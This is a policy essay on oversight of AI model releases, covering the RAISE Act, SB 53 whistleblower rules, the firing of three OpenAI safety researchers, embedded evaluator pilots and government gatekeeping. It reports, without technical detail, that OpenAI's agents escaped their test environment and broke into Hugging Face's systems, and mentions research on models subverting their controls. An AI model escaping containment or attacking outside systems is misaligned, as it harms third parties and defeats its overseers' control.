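New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), large developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. The shorter deadline will help after an incident, but it gives companies no new reason to disclose an override that has not yet caused harm.

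### Who the law protects

SB 53 protects "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester would normally qualify, but a salesperson who noticed an unapproved preview probably wouldn't. California's older whistleblower law protects employees more generally, but only when they report to certain authorities something they reasonably believe is illegal. It wouldn't protect the salesperson for reporting a launch they thought was unwise but legal.

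A covered employee may report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger linked to a catastrophic risk. An employee using the anonymous internal channel that large developers must provide needs only a good-faith belief.

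The person who reports gets monthly updates on the investigation, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. Greenberg Traurig's *California expands whistleblower retaliation protections for employees in the AI sector* (2025) adds that officers and directors receive quarterly summaries, except those whom a report implicates. This exception goes further than Anthropic's policy because it covers a chief executive. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue for damages, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

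SB 53 doesn't include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR among the people to whom employees can make protected disclosures, so an employee who takes a worry about a release to an evaluator can't count on the law for protection.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's outside inquiry into the break-in.

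OpenAI wrote on X that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company gave no specifics. In a statement to NPR, it added that each had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). An internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR said, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

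The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, and added that "talking to METR was my job" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni said the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She said she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

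The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Employers often have legal reasons to keep quiet about a dismissal, so OpenAI's silence on the details doesn't prove that it invented a pretext. Wang confirms that she opened a message she shouldn't have seen, although her explanation makes it sound minor. METR declined to comment. None of the three has alleged that OpenAI overrode a release decision.

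OpenAI calls its policies clear, but Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time". A dated document listing what staff could share with METR would have made it easy to tell which description was accurate. The three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups, and OpenAI said in a memo that it "strongly" agreed with their recommendations.

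An AI company should write those rules before an investigation begins. The rules should list what evaluators may see, name someone who can answer questions about unclear cases the same day, and require a record of the answers. Before the dismissal of anyone who has recently raised a safety concern or worked with an evaluator takes effect, the board's safety committee should review it. If the company fears a leak, it can suspend the person's access and keep them on full pay during the review. Korbak and his colleagues wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, but they had already lost their jobs.

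Even if every dismissal was justified, staff who don't know the reasons may decide that contact with evaluators is dangerous. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes more broadly that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

OpenAI continued to use outside evaluation, signing agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that pledge.

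The assessors' tasks are narrow. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). A second group has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Neither task includes checking whether OpenAI approved its releases, so an employee who found an unapproved release would still need another way to report it. Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work, so readers should at least learn what it couldn't examine.

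### Government as the last step

If the board won't act, or can't act in time, government is the remaining authority that can stop a release. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

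Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats this as licensing in practice. A company that has watched a competitor lose its best products for 19 days will probably not see early access as optional. The case against calling it licensing is that a licensing system normally has an application, published criteria and a decision the applicant can challenge. The order created no formal licence, and in early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

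The missing criteria matter more to a gatekeeper than the label. The events of June showed that officials can quickly remove a model from the market, but not what evidence would persuade them to do so or whether they would act on a dispute inside a company. Officials may also have their own reasons to block a model that passed its gate or to leave alone one that failed.

Courts are slower. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, nearly four months after the company disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped their test environment, and that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits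 from them. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. A lawsuit like this may change how a company handles later models, but it can't stop a release that is days away.

### Delay, leaks and false alarms

An escalation procedure could let any nervous employee halt a product, as executives may fear, if the company acts on reports without checking them first. Suppose staff report 50 suspected unapproved releases in a year and five of the reports are correct. If each report took a model offline for a day, the 45 false alarms would cause 45 days of lost service. If the gatekeeper's staff first spent two hours on each report looking for an approval, they would spend 100 hours in total and the false alarms would not interrupt service, but the five unapproved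 releases would each run for two hours longer.

This works only if the log is complete. If product teams often forget to record approved changes, staff will withdraw approved models by mistake, and people will soon learn to distrust the alarm, as Bayer's operators did with their centrifuge trip.

Leaks are a fairer worry, because every referral puts confidential information in front of more people. The company can leave the most sensitive details in the log's restricted file, since directors rarely need them to decide whether a launch should wait. Telling fewer people is also risky, because employees who can't get an answer inside the company have more reason to look for one outside. It's hard to know how often that happens, because people who leak seldom say why.

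Many industrial sites already accept some false alarms and give every worker stop-work authority, the right to halt a job that looks unsafe without being punished if the worry turns out to be mistaken. This is a useful model for the second procedure, in which an employee needs only an honest suspicion.

It is much harder to establish how many accidents stop-work authority prevents. A site where nobody stops a job may be safe, or its workers may be afraid to stop one. If accidents fall after a company introduces the authority, better training or equipment may be the reason, because managers who care about safety tend to change several things at once.

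A formal right to object also does little for people who expect to be ignored. If the gatekeeper's staff ask each reviewer individually for their view, as they should for the log, nobody has to interrupt a meeting to disagree.
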